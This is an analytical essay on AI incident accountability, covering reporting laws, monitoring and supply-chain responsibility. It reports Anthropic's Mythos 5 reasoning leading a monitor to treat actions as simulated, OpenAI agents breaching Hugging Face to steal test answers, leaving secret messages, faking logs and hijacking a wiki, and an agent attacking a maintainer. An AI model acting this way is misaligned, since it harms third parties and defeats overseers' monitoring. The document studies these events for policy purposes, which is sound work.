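The Irregular incidents may well have been social shirking, with each company leaving the connection to the other, but neither company has published anything to show that it skipped a check because it expected the other to do it. Anthropic describes something closer to having no redundancy at all. There was one real barrier, and the company relying on it had left it to another company. More layers would have helped, and on this point the case counts against Sagan.

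There is much better evidence that a single cause defeated several safeguards. Anthropic tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when researchers showed it only the actions, without the reasoning. The claim that the environment was a simulation had misled both the model and its monitor, so the two safeguards gave little more protection than one.

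The classifiers that Anthropic puts on its public models did better, and would have blocked all three incidents on which the company tried them. They flag activity that looks like hacking, regardless of what the model says about it. They would also block a legitimate hacking test, so developers turn them off. The company's new live monitors are meant to catch this behaviour when the classifiers are off, and they caught it reliably in its own trials.

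Sagan's point about bigger risks applies to the industry's decision about whether to give models internet access during tests. Irregular cut off access for the models it tests, according to Semafor, and does not plan to restore it until it has a new process for containing them. But its chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that testers need to get models as close as possible to real threats, which may require controlled access to the internet. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes a wider debate among security specialists over whether to connect such tests. Anthropic's practices already allow internet access where the company and its partner judge that they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. Realistic tests are valuable because a test that underrates a model could lead to a dangerous release. Still, if the industry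 uses better monitoring to justify internet access, it will lose some of the safety it gained.

Shirking could also return. Anthropic's practices call for verifying that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, but they don't specify who should do it. They are written for partners, so the partner presumably does, and the firm that built the environment would then be checking its own work. The more rigorous vendor checks that Anthropic promised in July could provide a second check, as long as Anthropic doesn't start treating a partner's signature on the list of practices as a substitute for checking itself.

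## Which authorities had to be told when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face

Hugging Face published the first public account of the breach, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company had found an autonomous AI agent inside its production systems and did not know whose it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to an internal test of their hacking ability, which they were taking with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI ran the test itself, so it had no partner to share the blame with, whereas Anthropic had Irregular. It is unclear whom OpenAI had to tell. Several authorities had some claim to a report, but OpenAI may not have owed one to any of them.

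Reporting deadlines usually run from the day a company finds out. Saunders relays a Reuters timeline in *AIPolitics 25*. The models first tried to escape around 9 July and were inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI staff noticed clues in their own logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first spoke on about 20 July. OpenAI said in its statement that its own security team discovered the activity, while the law firm HSF Kramer reports that OpenAI became aware of it only after Hugging Face went public. Both accounts can be true if the staff found the clues after reading Hugging Face's post, as the dates suggest.

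### What California counts as an incident

California's law on advanced AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable public safety agency within 24 hours. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, notes that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to report.

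Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. In the first, somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results. In the second, a catastrophic risk causes harm. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The third is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The breach killed and injured nobody, and nothing suggests that it caused damage approaching $1 billion.

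The fourth kind requires no injury, but the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied each condition to the breach and found them all open to argument.

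They thought in July that the models might have deceived OpenAI, but the public facts did not show whether the models had tried to hide anything. A month later the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their study of the models' behaviour. Mission Local reports that the study found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make the deception condition much easier to meet, because developers use activity logs to monitor their models.

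The condition about evaluations excludes only tests meant to bring out deception. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* wrongly says that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

They regard the last condition as the hardest. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, and stealing test answers is far from causing 50 deaths. But SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control among the routes to catastrophe. This incident involved both, and OpenAI called it unprecedented.

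The Office of Emergency Services took the narrower view. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, testified at a California Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His position is defensible, but he stated it before METR and Redwood Research had published their findings on the logs. The legislators may not have been well placed to question it. The Assembly's briefing paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and omitted the fourth kind, the only one that could have applied.

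The state would have learned little even from a compulsory report. On the form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it was using the model internally. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. The statute, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the office to send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027. This secrecy makes it hard to check whether developers comply. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

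### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses essentially the same definition but sets a much shorter deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of concluding that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The second trigger prevents a company from extending the deadline by putting off its conclusion. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply in July 2026.

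Illinois's law, SB 315, came later still. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). OpenAI's models first tried to escape three days later. Laws passed in the state's spring session normally take effect the following January, so OpenAI very probably had no duty to report under it in July. SB 315 goes further than California's law by requiring developers to have an independent auditor examine their safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). But Arnold and Llerena point out that all three states define an incident in the same way, so the breach would have raised the same doubts in Illinois as in California.

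### The model that OpenAI never released

OpenAI named two models in its disclosure. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI later described as a research prototype it had never intended to release. California's SB 53 covers a model once a developer has trained it with enough computing power, whether or not the developer releases it. The law also requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

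In Europe, whether OpenAI had to report the breach may depend on which model did the hacking. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (roughly, one of the most powerful models) to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. But the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market. If the prototype did most of the hacking, OpenAI could argue that the act doesn't cover most of the incident. The Commission could answer that GPT-5.6 Sol took part and that Article 55 covers that model, provided OpenAI had put it on the European market. The act has no rule for dividing an incident between a covered model and an uncovered one.

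The breach must also count as a serious incident. According to HSF Kramer, that depends on consequences that were still under investigation in late July. The Commission's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. If the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach and OpenAI learned of it on 18 July, a report was due by 23 July. Missing that date would have carried little immediate risk, since the Commission could not fine these providers until 2 August.

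Hugging Face's duties were clearer than OpenAI's, because legislators had long ago decided what a company must do after a break-in but had barely considered what it must do when its own software breaks into another company. Under European data protection law, a company that loses control of personal data must normally notify the authorities within 72 hours of learning of it. HSF Kramer stresses that this applies whether the intruder was a person or a machine. California also requires companies to disclose when hackers have taken people's data. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and began checking whether it had lost any customer data.

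### The German wiki

In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki. For about two months in the spring they used it as a message board and wrote roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found them. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and that the Commission later confirmed receiving a report from the company. The Commission's spokesperson would not say when OpenAI had sent it.

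The date of any report to the Commission matters because the standard is "without undue delay". Reuters had established that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company spoke publicly. A report sent during those weeks might have been reasonably prompt, but one sent after the researchers had published would have given the Commission information that was already in the news.

The wiki incident was much less serious than the breach. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. The incident does not clearly fit any of the code's deadlines, and SB 53 did not cover it. The Commission still received a report, which suggests that OpenAI either read its European duties broadly or chose to be cautious once the story was public.

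The Commission's rules depend on the provider noticing an incident. Hugging Face had a security team, which caught the intruder within days, but nobody was watching the abandoned website. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the takeover, and the AI Office had no means of its own to detect it. If the researchers had not found the posts, the takeover might never have been reported.

### Which federal body could have acted

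IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that no federal rule requires developers to report on their internal models or on incidents involving those models. The federal government therefore had only powers meant for other purposes.

Breaking into a company's computers is a crime, so prosecutors were the most obvious authority to tell. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But hacking offences generally require that someone intended the unauthorised access. HSF Kramer, discussing the equivalent British law, says it is untested how knowledge and intent apply to a person whose AI agent chose its own target. A prosecutor who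 cannot show that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face has a weak case, even if the test was very careless.

The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could act quickly. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on 12 June the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order the same month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

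The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis argues that these measures amount to a licensing system in practice. The argument is persuasive about the effect, because a company that has seen a competitor lose two products has good reason to treat a request as mandatory. But the measures lack much of what makes licensing fair. A licensing authority normally publishes its criteria, and an applicant can challenge a refusal. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was still declining to release information about the framework early that month.

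A check before release would not have prevented this breach either. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype, so the check would not have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol did the damage during a test with reduced safeguards, and approving the public version would not have prevented that.

On 4 October President Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). Thompson gave Clayton's post as an example of an overseer without enough power. To avoid the same weakness, the task force would need the power to obtain test records from companies and order changes.

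No American body has lead responsibility for what frontier models do during development. Existing bodies each have a power that might apply to a particular incident, but none has a duty to prevent such incidents.

### Several forums, each with a part

The breach is a clear example of what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The bodies OpenAI answered to applied such different criteria that it could satisfy most of them without any of them judging its conduct as a whole.

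| Forum | What it could examine | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| California's emergency office | Whether the breach was one of four kinds of incident | It decided that no report was due |
| California's attorney general | Whether OpenAI broke state law | SB 53 carries no penalty for not reporting an incident that falls outside it |
| European Commission | Whether OpenAI promptly reported a serious incident | Its authority over an unreleased prototype is doubtful |
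| Members of Congress | Whatever OpenAI chose to give them | They need a committee to issue a subpoena |
| METR and Redwood Research | How the models behaved from 26 June to 13 July | They agreed not to examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response |
| Commerce Department | Exports and planned releases | No federal rule required a report on an internal test |

METR and Redwood Research came closest to the facts, but the terms of their access kept them from examining OpenAI's own conduct. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it acknowledged that it had detected something irregular as early as May. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their report but told Mission Local that it hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures, and that what OpenAI knew, and when, remains an open question. The investigators could therefore establish what the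 models did, but not who at OpenAI knew enough to stop them or had the duty to.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has the best chance of answering those questions. He has announced an investigation and, unlike a nonprofit, can compel a company to hand over documents. But the investigation has to be about a breach of law. If OpenAI was careless in ways that no California statute forbids, Bonta may establish what happened without being able to do much about it.

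### Whether overlapping authorities help

Having several authorities is not a fault in itself, because one can pick up what another misses when the other is short of staff, too close to the industry, or wrong. The events of 2026 offer some support for this. California's emergency office saw no reportable incident at Hugging Face, but the state's attorney general opened an investigation anyway. The wiki takeover was outside SB 53, but a report on it went to Brussels.

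Overlap works best when each authority covers cases the others miss. California and the EU do this to some extent. California's law covers unreleased models, which Article 55 probably does not, while the EU requires providers to report serious harm to property or rights well below California's $1 billion threshold. But the breach chiefly involved an unreleased model, so it is doubtful that the EU required a report, and the harm was far too small to meet California's threshold.

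The three American states overlap much less usefully because they share a definition. If California's emergency office misses an incident because of that definition, its counterparts in New York and Illinois will miss it too. Sagan's warning that a single flaw can defeat every guard at once also applies to regulators. A decent argument for copying is that a company can follow one procedure in every state. OpenAI favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. But the more closely the states follow one another, the less reason there is to expect one to catch what another missed. New York could diverge over time, because its new office can write further reporting rules without waiting for the legislature.

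It might be better to keep several forums, each applying its own laws, but require one of them to assemble a full account of what happened and share it with the others. Arnold and Llerena come close to this in recommending that states share reports with governors, legislatures and the federal government. They expect federal authorities to lead where national security is at stake.

### Changes proposed since the breach

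On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had not supported until the governor signed it. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the changes would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

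The breach would clearly fall within that description. But a duty to monitor mainly keeps the company itself informed. Unless California also widens its definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect the next break-in, as the law required, and still not have to report it to the state.

Other critics worry about competition. Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, argues that the extra costs would protect established companies from newer rivals, though he concedes that the safeguards may be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The objection would be stronger if SB 53 applied to small companies, but few start-ups can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the law's threshold.

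OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session. On 28 October, Leathley (2026) reported in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that legislators had questioned AI executives at a hearing and were still calling for broader rules. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, concluded that California still had to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

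Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. In early September Wiener joined legislators from New York and Illinois in asking the leading companies to agree on a safety pact among themselves, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. A pact could take effect sooner than a statute, but the companies would be accountable to one another.

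Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report events that reveal something new about the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure, even if no one was hurt. Under present laws, they object, a company must often determine whether its model was deceptive, or whether the risk of catastrophe has risen, before it knows if it has to report. They argue that reports are meant to help the government answer those questions. They would keep the first notice short, let companies submit fuller accounts once an incident is under control, and give agencies the power to investigate.

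The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, takes a similar approach. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the bill defines a critical safety incident by four triggers, three of which require no harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and the largest would have to join a public federal register and disclose who owns them. The post is mostly favorable, but its criticism is that the government would see much more than it does now and could still act only on large events.

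## Cloud providers and the chain of services behind an AI product

The state laws on AI incidents impose duties on the companies that train the largest models, but most people use those models through products that other companies sell and run. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) traced the links between such companies in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They ran an automated web search for documents about 36 large model developers and used a language model to extract the relationships mentioned in them. They found about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 documents, including chip makers, investors and regulators. Excluding organisations that appeared only once or twice left 4,520.

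### One question and five companies

Suppose that, in the invented medicine case, a patient opens the hospital group's website and asks in Portuguese how much of a blood thinner to take. The software company's program adds its own instructions to the question and sends both to the cloud provider, which runs a copy of the developer's model. The model generates a request for the standard dose. The software company's program looks up the dose in a publisher's drug database and sends it back to the model. The model then generates an answer, which the patient reads a few seconds after asking, although nobody at any of the five companies has read the exchange.

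| | What it can see | What it can stop | What its terms say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Complaints, and records of conversations if it asks for them | The assistant on its own website | Patients should check every answer with a doctor |
| Software company | The question, the database's reply and the answer | Any single answer, or the whole assistant | The hospital group is responsible for medical use |
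| Cloud provider | Who the customer is, how much it uses and which version it runs; the text too, if the contract allows | The customer's account, or a change of version | It may change or withdraw the service, and does not answer for what customers build |
| Developer | Its own test results, but not this conversation | The release of a new version | Answers may be wrong, and customers must test them |
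| Database publisher | A search for one drug | Its own replies | It does not promise that the data suit any particular purpose |

These terms are fictional, but *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes a similar pattern in real AI services. Suppliers offer small customers standard contracts that they cannot negotiate. The suppliers reserve the right to change or cancel the service, and they disclaim legal responsibility for what happens when people use it. Each disclaimer may be reasonable on its own, since a database publisher can hardly foresee every use of its data, but together they leave the risk with the patient, who has probably never heard of four of the five companies and can only decide whether to trust the answer.

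No company in the table knows enough to see the danger. The developer knows that the new version is weak in Portuguese, while the software company knows that patients are asking it about doses. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why companies don't pass knowledge of a risk down the chain. A company may keep it confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also arise only when the parts work together. For example, if the database lists a weekly dose and the model reads it as a daily one, each supplier can say that its part met the contract.

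Reed and colleagues would leave the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI, but want regulators to take more account of what its suppliers contributed. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, funded the research and would benefit from leaving the main responsibility with the business that uses the AI.

### Renting instead of buying

Cobbe, Veale and Singh argued that renting AI as a service makes the problem of many hands worse, and later studies of AI supply chains build on their argument. When Nissenbaum warned about software modules in 1996, a company that bought one usually received a copy, which stayed the same until the company replaced it. A company that adds AI to its product now typically sends data to a supplier's computers and gets a result back. The supplier runs the model and can change it from one day to the next. Every answer depends on several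 companies' systems at the moment of use, and usually no company controls them all. The chain can differ from one request to the next, as when a camera system calls another firm's face recognition service only if it has detected a face.

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. This is a serious problem for laws that rely on risk assessments, because a proper assessment has to cover both how a developer built the model and what people use it for, and often no single company knows both.

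The companies also depend on one another unequally. A small firm may not be able to operate without its AI supplier, whereas the supplier has many customers and can do without any one of them. Cobbe and colleagues think this allows a few large firms, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to set the terms for everyone else. One of these firms may appear several times in one chain, for example by hosting both the application and the AI service that the application calls.

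Under European data protection law, for example, a "processor" only follows a customer's instructions and has few duties. Many suppliers describe themselves as processors in their contracts, even when they use the customer's data to improve their own products. The EU's highest court looks at who actually makes the decisions, whatever the contract says, but somebody has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate.

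The argument about control is convincing for rented models but weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A software company with its own copy decides when to change versions, although it probably still rents the machines and has to do more of its own testing. The claim about a few dominant firms is harder to judge, because Cobbe and colleagues reasoned from law, economics and known examples and did not measure the market. The map by Cen and colleagues could help test the claim, but a search that starts from 36 large developers will tend to make large developers look central, and public documents leave out private deals.

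### Whose job it is

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners from companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents about how they saw their own responsibility. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that someone elsewhere in the chain should deal with it.

One practitioner compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipe, which somebody else turns into gun barrels. Another had built translation demonstrations from ready-made components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying software, and he expected the client who deployed the final service to deal with any bias. People closer to the customer were not always more willing to take responsibility. A technical lead at a firm that made virtual reality products for the defence industry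 was relieved that programme managers kept him out of conversations with users.

Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that each programmer can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity is good engineering, but they argue that it also leads people to treat other firms and users as somebody else's concern. Some interviewees added that their companies wanted far more customers than anyone could know personally.

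There were exceptions. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported that the customer was using its software unethically. A team that disliked a proposal to track garment workers on video gave the project low priority until the client went away.

The sample was small, came partly from the researchers' own contacts and included only one woman, so the study cannot establish how common these attitudes are. But it shows how a gap in responsibility can arise without anyone being dishonest. The translation engineer was probably right that his client would know more about the final use, and the client could reply just as truthfully that the engineer knew more about the model. Thompson would not excuse either of them on that ground, because both could expect a translation system to be biased sometimes.

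Widder and Nafus doubt that ethics checklists can solve this, because checklists depend on engineers foreseeing every use of a component. They prefer to build on the relationships people already have with the next firm in the chain. One interviewee's company offered a version of its software only to people who registered an email address, which at least gave it a way to reach them.

### Who responds after an incident

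Companies seldom answer for harm after it occurs, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), so it matters more who feels responsible beforehand. The paper examines 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. The database's editors had labelled 163 reports on 48 of these incidents as responses. Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The others mostly recorded remarks to journalists or the reactions of people such as victims and legislators.

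Some of those remarks shifted blame to others in the chain. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running AI-generated articles under invented names, said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis made more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could adjust the algorithm to their own practice.

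Richards and colleagues found no response from a large technology company in the cases where another business had deployed its language model. They did find responses when such a company ran the chatbot itself, as with Microsoft's Tay and Google's Gemini. This is only weak evidence that selling through other businesses shields a developer, because the comparison involves only a few cases and a chatbot that carries Google's name attracts more press than one from an unknown firm.

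Another of their results suggests that many hands are not the main obstacle. If they were, companies that both develop and deploy a system should respond more often than others, because they cannot pass responsibility to another company. Such cases made up about 45 per cent of all incidents but only 33 per cent of those with a labelled response (16 of 48, compared with about 22 if the shares had matched). The shortfall could be chance, but the figures give no evidence that having one obvious company to ask produces more answers.

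Authorities with legal powers seem to matter more. In seven of the incidents with a labelled response, a company harmed users with a system it had both developed and deployed. The public knew which company it was (the "actor", in Bovens's terms) in all seven cases, but authorities with real powers (the "forum") held the company to account in only three, partly under existing trading and data laws. The other four mostly led to a statement or a temporary change to the product.

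Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) help explain why merging the companies in a chain would not be enough in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, which analyses the interests and bargaining power of everyone in a hypothetical chain. In their example, a company updates its medical dictation program and unknowingly makes it worse at transcribing some accents. The errors enter patients' records, and a second company's sepsis detection program, which reads those records, starts to miss cases. Several hospitals drop the sepsis program, so its maker loses money because of a change made by a company it may not know exists.

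If one company owned the whole chain, it could find and fix the fault more easily, but it would have little reason to admit the fault or pay compensation. A hospital might also have to give up the entire package to drop the transcription program. In a market of small independent firms, the hospital could switch to another sepsis program, but the new program might read the same faulty records. Hopkins and colleagues also consider a market in which one firm makes all the models and another runs the records system. The records firm would be well placed to notice a change, but it could not repair the models itself.

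The example cannot show how often such failures happen, but a similar failure has occurred in ordinary software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines around the world, and Delta sued the company. Investigators could trace that failure to one update, but Hopkins and colleagues note that AI supply chains have few standards for keeping the records that such tracing requires.

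### When nobody can find the operator

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, make the stronger claim that under some arrangements no one can be held to account, however hard people try. They reviewed 15 papers and reanalysed 27 interviews with technical, legal and social experts, which they had collected for a broader project. From these they drew up a list of 20 conditions that prevent accountability, including long supply chains, unclear laws and managers who are responsible on paper but have no authority to intervene.

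They then applied the list to OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent used a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could find out who was running it. OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability.

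The count of 17 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers found their papers by searching for words such as "unaccountable", which favours work that already expects accountability to fail, and they chose a case with a well-documented failure. They also accept that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes, which seems to apply to the matplotlib incident. Someone had started the agent, and if the companies supplying its model or its computing had been required to record their customers' identities, the maintainer might have had someone to complain to much sooner.

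### The American plan to identify cloud customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* to require American companies that rent out computing to verify who their foreign customers are and make their foreign resellers do the same. The proposal, published on 29 January 2024, responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and quickly moved to new ones. It would also let the department restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers from countries where abuse was common.

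The second part of the proposal would require a cloud provider to report to the department when it knew that a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and the training run. The department would decide which technical features brought a model under the rule and update them as the technology changed.

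An earlier consultation on the identity checks had drawn 21 comments. Commenters explained that cloud providers normally asked for an email address and a means of payment but had no common standard beyond that. Many supported keeping better records, while others warned that skilled hackers would evade the checks or that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. Most expected substantial costs. The law firm Fenwick, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, called the proposal's definition of covered services "expansive" because it included services that merely deliver web pages or look up web addresses.

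The department had not finalized the rule by March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the reports on training runs. The identity checks were based on a separate order, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

More recent American measures have focused on keeping advanced computing from China. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so a provider that suspected misuse and did not report it would not breach any duty.

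The department went further on 15 November and issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule should stop customers from avoiding export controls by renting computers in third countries. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) identifies China as the target.

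In most AI supply chains, cloud providers have no duty to gather information and no government department to answer to. The 2024 proposal would have given them both, but its purpose was to catch foreign attackers. It would not have helped the two patients in the medicine case, because the customer was a legitimate business that the provider already knew, and the fatal step was a change of version.

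### What a cloud provider can know

The case for giving cloud providers public duties is strongest for very large training runs. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run at SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. Any provider would notice a customer renting that many chips from the size of the bill alone. By contrast, answering one patient's question might take about a second on one chip.

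Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers could secure the machines, keep records, verify what customers report about their work and cut off those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues thought much of this was possible without reading customers' data. Providers already hold most of the usage information that can indicate whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing it has used.

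A provider can learn little about a customer's purpose from the same information. A training run can look much the same whether the customer is building a maths tutor or a tool for breaking into networks. To tell them apart, the provider might have to examine the training data or the finished model, which may contain trade secrets or medical records. Customers have a further reason to object when the provider is also a competitor, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all train their own models. If one of these companies trained a model in its own data centres, it would have to report on itself.

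Determined customers could also divide a run among several providers or rent through front companies. Each provider would see a modest job, and only an agency that received reports from all of them could add up the total. Identity checks are similarly limited for ordinary products. Cobbe and colleagues favour them but point out that they let a company see only a step or two further along the chain. In the medicine case, the cloud provider would learn more about the software company and perhaps nothing about the hospital group.

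These objections apply more to general inspection than to a narrow duty to report. Very few customers rent tens of thousands of chips at once, so a rule could require providers to identify those customers and report their largest runs without exposing anyone else's work. The rule could also require an agency to get a court order before inspecting a particular run.

For everyday products, it makes more sense to regulate what the cloud provider already controls, such as model version changes. A law could require providers to get a customer's confirmation, not just send a notice, before changing the model behind a medical product. The provider would only have to ask customers at sign-up whether their product gives medical advice, and would not have to read any patient's conversation.

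## How the EU AI Act divides duties among companies and enforcers

Unlike the American proposal, which would have put duties only on cloud providers, the EU AI Act puts separate duties on several kinds of companies in the AI supply chain and requires them to pass information to one another.

The Act has three main roles. The provider of a general-purpose AI model develops a model that can do many kinds of task and puts it on the market. The provider of an AI system sells an application under its own name, often running on another company's model. The deployer uses the system in its own work. In the medicine case, these would be the developer, the software company and the hospital group. The testing firm would have none of these roles, and the cloud provider probably wouldn't either.

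Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do, though providers may protect their trade secrets. Providers of the most powerful models have further duties, including reporting incidents under Article 55.

The heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, such as a medical device, or if it is a part that affects the safety of such a product. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for certain uses in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the courts. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, design it so that people can oversee it, make sure it complies before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions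 and put competent people in charge of oversight. If the system looks dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider.

It is often hard to tell whether a system is high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a 2023 study, done before the Act was final, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI. Agents are especially hard to classify because their uses change. A legal agent that analyses leases could, during a lawsuit, do something close to weighing evidence for a court.

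### When a customer becomes the provider

Companies often change AI products after buying them, and Article 25 determines when this makes them the provider. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on a system already on the market, although the two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently. It also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, meaning it makes a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The same applies if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk.

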